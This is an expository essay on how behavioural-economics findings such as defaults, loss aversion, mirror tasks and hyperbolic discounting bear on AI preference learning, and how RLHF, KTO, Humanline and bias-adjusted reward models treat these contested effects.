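An assistant that chooses defaults also influences the evidence it learns from. Suppose a calendar assistant has to decide whether meetings should last an hour or half an hour. If it asked users without preselecting either, 45% would choose an hour and 55% half an hour. Using Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations:

- If it preselects an hour, 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.45 = 54% of users choose an hour.
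- If it preselects half an hour, 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.55 = 63% choose half an hour.

Most users seem to prefer whichever meeting length the assistant preselects. The same would happen for any two options if between 40% and 60% of people would choose each when neither is preselected. After 10,000 meetings with an hour preselected, the majority for an hour would be more than eight standard errors above 50%, and an assistant that ignored the effect of its own default would be almost certain, wrongly, that most users prefer an hour.

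The assistant couldn't safely use published estimates to subtract the effect, because the 17-point advantage comes from students' answers to hypothetical questions, and Jachimowicz and colleagues' results vary too much to rely on an average. It could instead measure the effect by preselecting each length for a random half of its users. In this example, 54% of users would choose an hour when it was preselected and 37% when it wasn't. That difference would show that the default matters, but to learn what people would choose without a default, the assistant would have to give some users none.

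If users read the one-hour default as advice, they accept it because they think the assistant has learned what suits them. Their acceptance then makes the assistant more confident in the default. Both become more certain without learning anything about how long the meetings should be.

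## Experiments that try to separate mistakes from preferences

An assistant can vary a default at random to measure how much the default changes people's choices, but this doesn't show which of those choices to trust. Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They usually exclude suspected mistakes from the welfare-relevant domain, the set of choices they use to judge welfare. Several recent experiments have tested ways of deciding which choices to exclude.

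### What makes a choice improvable

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if a planner with the person's aims and information, but no limits on calculation, would have chosen differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be worth taking. For example, someone who picks a phone contract after a quick look may be right not to spend an hour comparing the others. Her choice is still improvable, because an assistant that could compare them all in a second might find a better one.

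A test for improvable choices can justify removing a choice from the welfare-relevant domain, but it can't prove that the remaining choices are sound, because they may contain kinds of error that the test isn't designed to detect. False alarms are worse than misses because another test may catch a missed error, whereas a false alarm leads to discarding evidence of what the person values.

In Bernheim and colleagues' framework, a person has a set of options, X, and some information, I. F(· | x, I) describes how likely each consequence is if she chooses option x, and u ranks these prospects by her own aims. Her best choice is the option x in X that gives the highest value of:

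u(F(· | x, I))

She can fall short of this in three ways:

- She misunderstands the problem, for example by overlooking an option or getting the odds wrong.
- She judges by the wrong aim, ranking the prospects by some other function, v, instead of u.
- She fails to optimise, which means that she understands her options and her aims but doesn't find or pick the best option.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove that someone judged their options by the wrong aim. Suppose a researcher claims that people drink too many sugary drinks because they care too little about their health. The researcher might show that these people don't know the risks or never thought about them, but that would be evidence of a misunderstanding rather than a wrong aim. If someone knows all the consequences and still prefers the drink, the researcher has no further facts to offer them.

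The same applies to a woman who refuses an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, knows the odds, and explains that losses matter twice as much to her as gains. Experiments can provide evidence that she misunderstood the gamble or failed to optimise, but they can't show that it is wrong to give losses more weight than gains.

People who fail to optimise can also look less cautious than they are. Someone who dislikes small risks may find it hard to work out how much she dislikes them, and choose the option with the higher average payoff instead. A learner that treats maximising average winnings as correct behaviour would not classify her choice as a mistake.

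### Lotteries without risk

The mirror method keeps the difficulty of a task but removes the feature that people supposedly have preferences about. If people undervalue a lottery only because they dislike risk, they should stop undervaluing it when the risk is gone.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In one example, 90 boxes contained $25 each and 10 were empty. The lottery paid the contents of one box, opened at random. A second task, called the mirror, used the same boxes but paid their average contents, a certain $22.50. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is an error, whatever the participant's attitude to risk.

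In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by choosing between the boxes and a list of simple payments. They valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts, overvaluing small chances of winning and undervaluing large ones, and doing the reverse with losses. The pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors, even though these involved no chance.

To measure loss aversion, Oprea asked how large a prize would make people accept a coin toss that could lose them $10 or $15. The answers implied a lambda between 1.5 and nearly 2. The mirror of a toss to win $16 or lose $10 pays half the difference, which is $3 for certain. Someone with a lambda of 1.75 who treated it like a lottery would turn it down, even though she could not lose money by accepting. Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

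The same people tended to show the pattern in both tasks, with a correlation of 0.62. Most participants (59%) showed it at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries. If the pattern came purely from preferences about risk, people would show it only in lotteries, but just 14% did.

Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause, because using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. The result was weaker among students playing for five times the stakes, whose loss aversion was 54% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

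Oprea concluded that these patterns are largely mistakes that people make when something is hard to value, and that policymakers should not treat them as preferences. He did not claim that nobody dislikes losses. The part of loss aversion that disappears when the risk is removed may be a real preference, or it may consist of errors that people make because risk makes the task harder. In a 2019 experiment by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, removing the uncertainty about an object's value reduced the rate of overbidding by 20 percentage points.

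### Delays without waiting

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, applied the same method to hyperbolic discounting. They asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months. The same people also valued mirrors, such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times and paid immediately. Each shrinking removed 4%, so this mirror was worth:

50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64

Each step removes the same fraction, as in exponential discounting, so a hyperbolic answer is an error. But people undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to their answers gave a present-bias factor, b, of 0.85, although nobody had to wait for anything. Their behaviour with mirrors had a correlation of 0.34 with their behaviour with real delays.

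Two results from other groups of participants also suggest that difficulty plays a part. People who were confident in their choices discounted almost exponentially. People discounted more hyperbolically when the experimenters wrote the payments or delays as algebraic expressions, which are harder to read.

A learner that infers b from the shape of someone's discount curve could therefore mistake trouble with repeated percentages for impatience. Enke and colleagues found that this problem can be avoided by delaying both payments by the same amount and checking whether people become more patient. The Berkeley experiment on tedious work doesn't depend on the shape of the curve either, because it compared plans with later choices.

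### Were the participants confused?

In 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed Oprea's lottery data and attributed the results to a confusing design. Before valuing any boxes, participants answered questions about how lotteries and mirrors paid out, and 75% made at least one error. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that most of the other 25% priced mirrors correctly and priced lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

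About 21% of participants gave values that made no sense on any theory, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. In earlier studies, only about 3% did.

Careless answers can look like prospect theory. Suppose 80% of people value a mirror correctly, while the other 20% pick a number at random between $0 and $25. When 10 of the 100 boxes contain $25, the average valuation is:

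0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50

When 90 boxes contain $25, it is:

0.8 × 22.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $20.50

The group seems to overvalue the small payment and undervalue the large one, although most people in it make no error and the median valuation is correct. People who are careless with mirrors are probably careless with lotteries too, which would produce a correlation between the two. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, summarises a revised version of the critique that makes this argument. Random answers could also produce the hyperbolic pattern in the discounting mirrors, by lowering the high values of short delays and raising the low values of long ones.

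Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that his critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the mean valuations of mirrors still differed significantly from the correct values, in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three-quarters of the deviations went that way, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was similarly strong. He added that the questions were meant as training. Anyone who answered wrongly had to try again, and people made fewer errors as they went.

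The mean and the median are both correct. The mean shows that people who misprice mirrors tend to err in a particular direction, while the median shows that a typical person who understood the instructions priced mirrors correctly and still priced lotteries differently from their average payoffs. The median result matters more for a value learner, which has to interpret one person's choices at a time. Other people's errors with mirrors are weak evidence that someone who prices mirrors correctly is making a mistake with lotteries.

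Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show these patterns without risk, but calls Oprea's inference from this logically flawed. Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general principles of perception, such as people's tendency to respond to changes rather than absolute levels, so they would expect similar patterns in riskless tasks. Finding them there supports the theory. A preference can also be about risk even if it shares its causes with other preferences.

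Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "preference". Oprea uses the word only for what should count towards a person's welfare, while Wakker uses it for whatever people's choices reveal, sensible or not. Both consider the patterns irrational. A learner that followed either would put lambda in the behavioural model rather than the reward function. Wakker would also use prospect theory to work out how lambda had distorted a choice and correct for it.

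### Three tests of the same choices

Bernheim and colleagues compared three tests in a series of experiments with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of coloured tickets. One bag might pay $23 for certain, while the other gave an 80% chance of $30. The sure payment was $1 above the other bag's average payoff about half the time and $1 below it otherwise. Someone who cared only about average payoffs would have taken the sure payment about half the time, but people took it about three-quarters of the time.

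When the experimenters cut every chance of winning to a fifth, so that the choice was, for example, between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30, the share of participants choosing the safer option fell by about 15 percentage points. This is called the common ratio effect. It conflicts with standard economic theory, in which scaling down both chances equally should not change anyone's choice.

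Participants filled in a table of the odds and payoffs for each option, which tested their understanding. They also rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The third test, pattern matching, used riskless versions of the same choices, much like Oprea's mirrors. If people's errors in the riskless versions follow the same pattern as their lottery choices, this method treats the pattern as an error in the lotteries too.

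The tests gave conflicting answers about people's caution:

| Test | How often people chose the sure payment | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 75% with a correct table, 67% with an incorrect one | Misunderstanding doesn't explain caution |
| Confidence | 78% when confidence was at least 50, 43% when it was lower | The errors are the choices that lack caution |
| Pattern matching | 76% in lotteries, 64% for its counterpart in the riskless versions | Caution is an error |

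The tests' results for the common ratio effect differed in the same way. Whether a learner concluded that people dislike small risks would therefore depend on which of three published methods it used to clean its data.

The check of understanding is probably the safest to act on, because someone who has the odds wrong isn't choosing between the options actually on offer. But in the riskless versions, where the better option is a matter of fact, it missed about a quarter of the wrong choices. Some people filled in the table correctly and still chose the smaller amount, perhaps because they didn't trust their own arithmetic.

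### Why low confidence can mislead

People can doubt a choice without thinking that they chose badly, so doubt alone may not justify discounting the choice. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 more people why they weren't fully confident. Only 22% of the lottery choices had a top-rated reason that implied a poor decision, such as not understanding the options or relying on a bad shortcut. For half of the choices, the top-rated reason was not knowing what the chosen option would pay. Someone who takes a good gamble can be unsure of winning and still be happy with her decision.

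Enke and Graeber (2026) replied in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* that people had understood the question about confidence. They repeated the survey with 206 people and asked a follow-up question of those who mentioned the unknown payoff. In 74% of the cases where this was the top-rated reason, people answered that not knowing the payoff made it hard to tell which lottery they preferred. So people seem to be reporting doubts about their decisions, at least most of the time.

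Enke and Graeber agree, however, that low confidence doesn't reliably reveal mistakes. They propose that low confidence often reflects imperfect information about one's own preferences. Suppose a woman can't tell exactly how much she dislikes risk and makes the best choice she can. A planner who knew no more about her preferences than she does would choose the same way, so it is hard to call her choice a mistake, though it doesn't precisely reveal her preferences either.

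If this is right, a learner should keep a choice the person was unsure about, but allow for a wider range of values that could explain it. For example, the learner might narrow lambda to between 1.8 and 2.2 if she refuses a bet with great confidence, but only to between 1.2 and 3 if she hesitates.

### Why a matching pattern can mislead

Pattern matching fails when people mistake the riskless task for a lottery. They then apply their usual attitude to risk, so the patterns match whether or not that attitude is an error. The method makes this confusion more likely because the two tasks have to look alike.

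When participants filled in the table before choosing, they described 12% of riskless tasks as risky. They chose the "safe" option 71% of the time in simple tasks that they misread this way, and 53% of the time in the other simple tasks, close to the correct 50%.

Bernheim and colleagues also ran a version closer to Oprea's, with 1,200 participants and the same display for both kinds of task. In the riskless task, clearer instructions and a reminder that there was no risk reduced the share choosing the "safe" option from 60% to 53%. In the real lotteries, people chose the safe option at least 76% of the time with or without these changes.

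Some people weren't confused. They understood that there was no risk but avoided options that required a calculation, apparently because they might get it wrong. They were also being cautious about an uncertain outcome, so their choices don't show that caution is a mistake. The match between riskless and lottery choices would be a reason to treat the lottery choices as mistakes if people made the same errors in both tasks, but the evidence suggests that they approached the tasks differently. In one experiment, 82% said they had done calculations for the riskless tasks, compared with 48% for the lotteries.

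These experiments are also relevant to Oprea's claim that the training from his questions cleared up people's confusion. In Bernheim and colleagues' data, people who made errors on similar questions were more likely to misread riskless tasks later, even though they had seen the correct answers. People who made no errors were slightly more cautious with lotteries, which is hard to explain if caution comes from inattention. In Oprea's data, however, people who made errors showed somewhat stronger patterns in lotteries.

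This is a serious problem for the argument that mirrors expose caution as a mistake, but it doesn't prove that caution is a preference. It also applies less directly to loss aversion, because the worst outcome in Bernheim and colleagues' lotteries was winning nothing. Nobody has yet shown that better instructions remove the apparent loss aversion from mirrors with negative amounts.

### Letting people change their choices

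An experimenter can show people a conflict and ask what they want to do about it, rather than infer that a choice is a mistake. In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. One of the six rules was transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

When a person's choices broke a rule she had endorsed, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed her both and let her reconsider. Many people kept the rule and changed their choices. Because people could also drop the rule, they were under less pressure to give the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. Oprea cites this study as direct evidence that people's lottery choices can fail to reveal the preferences they endorse.

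This method is attractive for a value learner because the person supplies the standard for what counts as a mistake. Take the woman who refuses a single $150/$100 gamble but accepts a series of 100. An assistant could show her both decisions and explain how likely she is to lose money overall. If she then accepts the single gamble, her mistake was probably looking at it in isolation. If she rejects the series instead, or stands by both decisions, her dislike of each loss is more likely to be a real preference.

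But people don't always resolve a conflict when they see it. Kahneman and Tversky's participants still wanted to give both of their conflicting answers about the disease programmes. A person may also have no conflict to resolve. Someone who consistently gives losses twice the weight of gains, and is happy to do so, may not break any rule she accepts.

With hyperbolic discounting, the result may depend on when the assistant asks. Consider the person who plans to wait an extra day for $110 but later takes the $100. She will probably call taking the $100 a mistake if the assistant shows her both choices a month ahead, but she may decide that the plan was too strict if it waits until the $100 is available. Similarly, a mug owner still owns the mug when she compares her buying and selling prices. In both cases, the feature that researchers argue about (the timing of the reward or ownership of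 the mug) is still present when the person revises her choice.

### How the question changes the answer

Measured preferences also depend on how researchers ask. In another version of the lottery experiment, Oprea had 100 people state their valuations directly instead of choosing from a list, using a procedure like the random-price one in the mug experiments. Loss aversion was weaker with this method. Switching methods changed people's valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, and it had nearly the same effect on mirrors as on lotteries.

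A 2025 meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues also found that measured risk attitudes vary with the elicitation method. If a person's lambda is 1.8 on a list and 1.2 when she names a price, at least one of these numbers reflects how she was asked as well as her values. A learner that observed only one method would not detect the difference and would underestimate the uncertainty in its estimate.

Averaging the two numbers might not help, since both methods might bias her answers in the same direction. The learner could instead include the method in its behavioural model, with one lambda for her and a separate distortion for each kind of question. Her answers alone can't determine all of these numbers, because adding 0.3 to her lambda and subtracting 0.3 from each distortion would fit equally well. To determine them, the learner would need a question with a known distortion. A mirror might provide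 one, since its correct value isn't in doubt.

### What a learner could do with the tests

An assistant could combine several of these tests after the woman refuses the $150/$100 gamble. It should first ask what she thinks the odds and payoffs are. If she believes she has only a one-in-three chance of winning, her refusal isn't evidence about how she weighs losses in an even bet.

If she understands the gamble, the assistant could offer its mirror. It would describe a gain of $150 and a loss of $100 and promise her the average of the two, which is $25 for certain. Before interpreting her answer, it should ask her what she expects to receive:

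| Her response to the mirror | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|
| She refuses, thinking she might lose $100 | She has mistaken the mirror for a gamble, so this refusal adds nothing |
| She refuses, although she knows it pays $25 | She has trouble choosing when a task takes this form, so her original refusal is suspect |
| She accepts because she knows it pays $25 | The form of the task is a less likely reason for her original refusal |

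Even the last response doesn't show that she was right to refuse the gamble. She may have overestimated how much losing $100 would hurt, and the mirror can't test for this because it removes the loss along with the risk. The assistant would need to know how she felt after real losses.

Mirrors for the other effects would have similar limits. The token markets in the mug experiments worked like one. They made confusion about the procedure an unlikely cause of the endowment effect, but they didn't explain why owners wanted more for the mugs. For status quo bias, an assistant could preselect a payment of $9 when $10 was also available. Anyone who left the $9 in place almost certainly wasn't paying attention. But a person who switched to $10 might still leave her pension contribution rate unchanged out of inertia, because choosing a rate is much harder than comparing two payments.

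The learner also has to check both the bets she refuses and the bets she accepts for errors. If it checks only her refusals, it will remove some of the evidence that she dislikes losses but keep all the evidence that she doesn't. Suppose she refuses 60 bets and accepts 40, and she misunderstands a quarter of each. Removing only the misunderstood refusals leaves 45 refusals and 40 acceptances, so the share she refuses falls from 60% to 53%. Removing the misunderstood acceptances too leaves 45 refusals and 30 acceptances, so the share stays at 60%.

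## How current preference-training methods treat these effects

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare large numbers of a language model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer raters prefer. Standard RLHF doesn't check which of the raters' choices are mistakes, but every version of RLHF has to assume something about errors in those choices. That assumption determines whether the method treats loss aversion and the other contested effects as values.

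### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score, r. They typically assume the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

As in the tea and coffee example, a rater picks an answer that is 1 point better 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons:

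−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that standard RLHF assumes each rater has a fixed utility for every answer and sometimes picks the worse one because of random noise. A bias that pushes every choice in the same direction is not random, so it ends up in the reward model's scores. If raters keep favouring advice to leave a pension unchanged, for example, the model learns to score that advice highly. Standard RLHF therefore treats all four contested effects as values wherever they influence the comparisons.

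Like any value learner, a reward model needs some behavioural model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the training loss is under-specified without one.

The standard model also assumes that all raters share the same preferences, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved. Suppose two people rate a financial assistant that can advise taking or refusing an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. One has a lambda of 2, so the gamble is worth −$25 to her. The other has a lambda of 0.5, so it is worth +$50 to him. If $25 corresponds to 1 point of reward, she prefers the advice to take the gamble 27% of the time, and he prefers it 88% of the time. In training data drawn equally from both, that advice is preferred 57% of the time, so the reward model values the gamble at about $7.50.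 That value is wrong for both raters and for someone who cares only about average winnings, to whom the gamble is worth $25. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says more generally that pooling comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference, because the result depends on how developers sample and combine them.

### A training loss borrowed from prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built the value function from prospect theory into training. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, and no comparisons. The loss for one answer is:

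Good answer: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

Bad answer: λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

Here r measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the language model is to give this answer than a reference copy of the model. It is not a score from a separate model. β sets how quickly the curve flattens and does not represent the rater's reliability.

The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the answers the model now gives. A good answer therefore counts as a gain only if it has become more likely by more than this average. Raising r for every answer at once doesn't help, because z₀ rises too. Removing z₀ lowered scores by about 4 percentage points on two reasoning benchmarks. z₀ describes the state of the model during training, whereas the reference point in psychology is what a person has or expects.

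The weights λ_D and λ_U replace lambda. To see what they do, suppose a share p of raters label an answer good and the rest label it bad. If z₀ stays fixed, training makes the answer more likely when:

p × λ_D > (1 − p) × λ_U

The weights determine how much approval the answer needs. With equal weights, more than half of the raters must approve of it. If bad labels count 2.25 times as much as good ones, as in the most famous estimate of lambda, more than 69% must approve.

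Kahneman-Tversky Optimization gives good answers (λ_D) and bad answers (λ_U) a weight of 1 by default, so it has no loss aversion unless someone adds it. For equal numbers of good and bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest making λ_D between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U, which lowers the required approval to between 40% and 50%. When they halved λ_D, so that bad answers counted twice as much as good ones, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. Doubling λ_D also lowered the score, but by less. These benchmarks have correct answers, so the results don't show how much people dislike a bad answer. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, Ethayarajh and colleagues say that a heavier weight on bad answers may work better.

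Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the asymmetry between gains and losses that KTO lacks by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that DPO also has an implied value function, log σ(z), where z is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. Starting from z = 0, a gain of 1 raises this function by 0.38 and a loss of 1 lowers it by 0.62, which looks like a lambda of 1.63. But DPO gets this function from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a rater who is not loss averse. The shape of a training loss is therefore poor evidence of what a method assumes about people.

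KTO tries to maximise a value function that can weigh losses more heavily than gains, which amounts to endorsing whatever asymmetry the designer puts in. A learner that treated the asymmetry as a distortion would try to work backwards through it to what the rater really wants. But the designer chooses the weights for performance, without measuring how loss-averse any rater is. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that a value function for monetary gambles is almost certainly different from how people judge text. KTO is best understood as a useful training technique inspired by psychology, and its success is not evidence that loss aversion is a value.

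KTO works well. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for one trained with DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because KTO largely ignores examples that are very hard to fit, many of which may be mislabelled.

They also prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the comparisons unchanged. This shift can, however, move those answers from below a fixed reference point to above it. A rater who prefers A to B may be pleased with both or disappointed by both, and a learner given only her comparison can't distinguish the two cases.

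In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) adapted the KTO loss for controlling robots. They give safe and unsafe stretches of behaviour separate weights, which they describe as reflecting loss aversion. The weights depend on the ratio of safe to unsafe examples and a tuning parameter, so again they don't come from anyone's attitude to losses.

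### Copying how people perceive chances

KTO leaves out the other half of prospect theory, the way people distort probabilities, on the grounds that nobody sees all the answers a language model might give. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds this distortion back. In its example, a gamble has a 60% chance of paying $50 and a 20% chance of paying $100. Someone who overweights extreme outcomes might treat these chances as 50% and 30%.

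Liu and colleagues used this idea to explain why online training usually beats offline training. In online training, the model keeps producing new answers for a scoring system to grade, while offline training uses a fixed set of answers. They argue that the online answers are closer to what people perceive the model can produce. They also prove that clipping, which common online methods use to limit how far each update can move the model, is a special case of sampling with a human-like distortion of probability.

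Their own method changes offline training by regularly updating the reference copy of the model and limiting the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each token (a word or part of a word) to between 0.22 and 4.48. In tests of instruction following, online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those from offline training, and the two changes closed this gap. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* gives the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo as just over 15% for ordinary offline training and roughly 25% with the changes. With one algorithm, the new method was more than six times faster than online training. In mathematics, a model that generated new practice answers 64 times less often matched online training, at 59.3% on a standard test.

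These savings are large, but they are weak evidence about human perception. Most of the improvement in instruction following came from updating the reference copy, although clipping was needed to close the gap completely. The method also helped with mathematics, where the correct answer doesn't depend on human opinion. Both results would make sense if the changes simply made training more efficient. Liu and colleagues did not measure how raters perceive a model's chances, and they acknowledge that the curve for monetary gambles may not apply.

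If the curve does apply, their method treats the overweighting of extreme outcomes as part of the human utility that training should maximise, rather than as an error to remove. According to Chicago Booth, Ethayarajh says that the Chinese coding model GLM-5 used this approach together with online training.

### From one β to a β for every choice

Other researchers have tried to allow for bias by adjusting β, the rater's assumed reliability. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether fitting β to each kind of feedback works better than setting it to 1. They gave simulated people a known reward function, estimated β from how reliably those people pursued it, and used that β to infer other reward functions.

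Fitting β helped with two systematic biases, short-sightedness and a tendency to focus on the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help with optimism about how likely good outcomes were, because the β that fitted an optimist pursuing one goal often didn't fit the same optimist pursuing another. Even where fitting helped, a learner that knew the true bias often did much better. The short-sighted people discounted exponentially, so the experiment did not test whether fitting β can deal with abandoned plans.

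Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because the learner becomes too confident in people's mistakes. In a study with seven people, fitting β helped when they demonstrated a task using awkward controls. It made little difference when they compared two options, because they did that almost perfectly.

As the smoker example showed, a single β can't correct a mistake that someone makes most of the time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Tiffany Horter and colleagues, therefore gives every comparison its own β:

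1. A language model acts as a judge. It estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias.
2. The algorithm calculates β = σ(k(θ − D)). In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40.
3. The reward model trains on the loss −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))).
4. The language model trains to earn a high score from the reward model.

With these settings, β is 0.998 when D is 0.2, 0.5 when D is 0.4, and 0.002 when D is 0.6. The method therefore keeps choices that the judge rates as reliable and effectively deletes those rated as unreliable.

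The main experiment used questions about 29 biases, each with one answer counted as biased and one counted as unbiased. Horter and colleagues simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. After training with the new method, the model gave the unbiased answer to 67.6% of new questions, up from 42.4% before training. Models trained on the same data with a fixed β gave the unbiased answer only about 1.7% of the time, because they had learned to copy the majority. When five out of six labels favoured the biased answer, the new method still reached 53.5%.

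The model's improvement over the fixed-β baseline depended heavily on how well the judge could identify the biased answer. The improvement was over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the judge did so more than 85% of the time, and at most 1 point for four biases where the judge was close to guessing.

### Who decides what the judge flags?

The experiment shows that the method can recover the unbiased answers when someone has already decided which answers those are. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues wrote the questions to test language models and published them in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). They chose 30 biases from a chart of 188, mainly by counting how many management publications mentioned each one. All four contested effects are among the 30. A count of mentions shows that researchers discuss an effect, but not that they agree it is an error.

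The test for loss aversion shows how much can depend on a question's wording. It offers a sure gain, such as $100, or a coin toss that pays some multiple of $100 on heads and loses $100 on tails. The test counts consistently choosing the sure gain as bias. Malberg and colleagues specify a multiple above 2 and say that the coin toss pays more on average, but that is true only if the multiple is above 3. With a multiple of 2.5, the coin toss is worth $75 on average, so someone with no loss aversion should take the $100.

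Malberg and colleagues test for status quo preference by swapping which of two options is already in place and checking whether the preference switches too. Horter and colleagues' judge can't make this check because it evaluates one comparison at a time. If a rater prefers to keep her current supplier, that comparison doesn't show whether she would have preferred the other supplier had it been the current one. The endowment effect is also a difference between two answers, a selling price and a buying price, and neither price is biased when considered alone.

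Horter and colleagues checked the judge against 20 labelled examples of each bias, and reversed its scores for biases where they tended to point the wrong way. This correction is sensible for an obvious fallacy. For loss aversion, though, a judge that rated caution as reasonable would appear to be making errors, and the correction would make its scores agree with the labels.

Horter and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have "shown that humans make less rational choices". That defence works for the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but not for the four contested effects, because researchers still disagree about what the experiments show. Horter and colleagues nevertheless give sensitivity to losses and hyperbolic discounting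 as examples of how expressed preferences can depart from people's real intentions.

### Separating risk attitudes from rewards

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the distortion instead of deleting the choices it affects. The learner separately infers what a person values and how she weighs losses and probabilities.

This could matter when the risk changes. Suppose a woman would accept a delay worth 2 points to avoid a 1% chance that a robot bumps into someone. A learner that assumes expected utility, meaning that people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, infers that she rates a collision at −200. But if she treats a 1% chance as 5%, she rates it at only −40. To avoid a 10% chance of a collision, the learner would accept a delay worth 20 points, while she would accept only 6 if she treats 10% as 15%.

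Tung and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. Each action led to a range of possible outcomes, which differed in features such as progress towards the goal and number of collisions. Some simulated users followed expected utility, and others followed prospect theory with a lambda of 2.25 or 3. Each learner did best with users who matched its assumptions. With prospect-theory users, the prospect-theory learner kept improving as it saw more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner continued to make worse choices. The prospect-theory learner did worse with expected-utility users because of its extra parameters.

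The experiment didn't involve people, so it doesn't show which learner would do better with real raters. Tung and colleagues scored each learner by how far its choice of action fell short of the simulated user's own choice, so a learner could also do well by reproducing her distortions along with her values.

### One rater, five methods

These methods can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, the woman with a lambda of 2 prefers advice to refuse the $150/$100 gamble 73 times and advice to take it 27 times.

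| Method | What it learns from her choices | What the assistant advises |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Refusing is better by $25 | Refuse |
| Single fitted β | Refusing is better, by an amount that depends on β | Refuse |
| KTO with equal weights | Refusing is good 73% of the time, taking the gamble 27% | Refuse |
| β for each choice, if the judge flags refusals | Taking the gamble is better by about $290 | Take it |
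| Prospect-theory learner, if it also sees other bets | Her lambda is 2, and the gamble is worth $25 on average | Depends on whether lambda counts |

For KTO, the table assumes that each comparison becomes one good label and one bad label, which is how Ethayarajh and colleagues converted their data. Her labels already reflect her loss aversion, so a designer who gave bad labels extra weight would add a second asymmetry to hers.

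The $290 assumes that the judge gives her refusals a D of 0.8 and her acceptances a D of 0.2. The 73 refusals then have almost no influence, so the reward model is fitted almost entirely to the 27 acceptances and gives the gamble a very high score. Even someone who is sure that loss aversion is a mistake should object, because the gamble is worth only $25 on average. In practice, training would probably stop before the score rose that far, but the data would keep pushing it up. Because the judge removes choices according to whether she accepted or refused, the remaining choices can't show how strong her preference is.

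The prospect-theory learner avoids this problem because it keeps all 100 choices, but it needs other bets to distinguish her lambda from her other values. If its designers judged it by whether it chooses what she would choose, as Tung and colleagues did, it would keep her lambda and advise her to refuse.

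## Choosing for people while a bias remains disputed

An assistant that has measured a woman's lambda correctly still has to accept or refuse the $150/$100 gamble for her. The offer might expire long before researchers agree on whether lambda belongs among her values. Economists who advise governments face the same problem, and some have proposed rules for acting while the dispute continues.

### Acting only where choices agree

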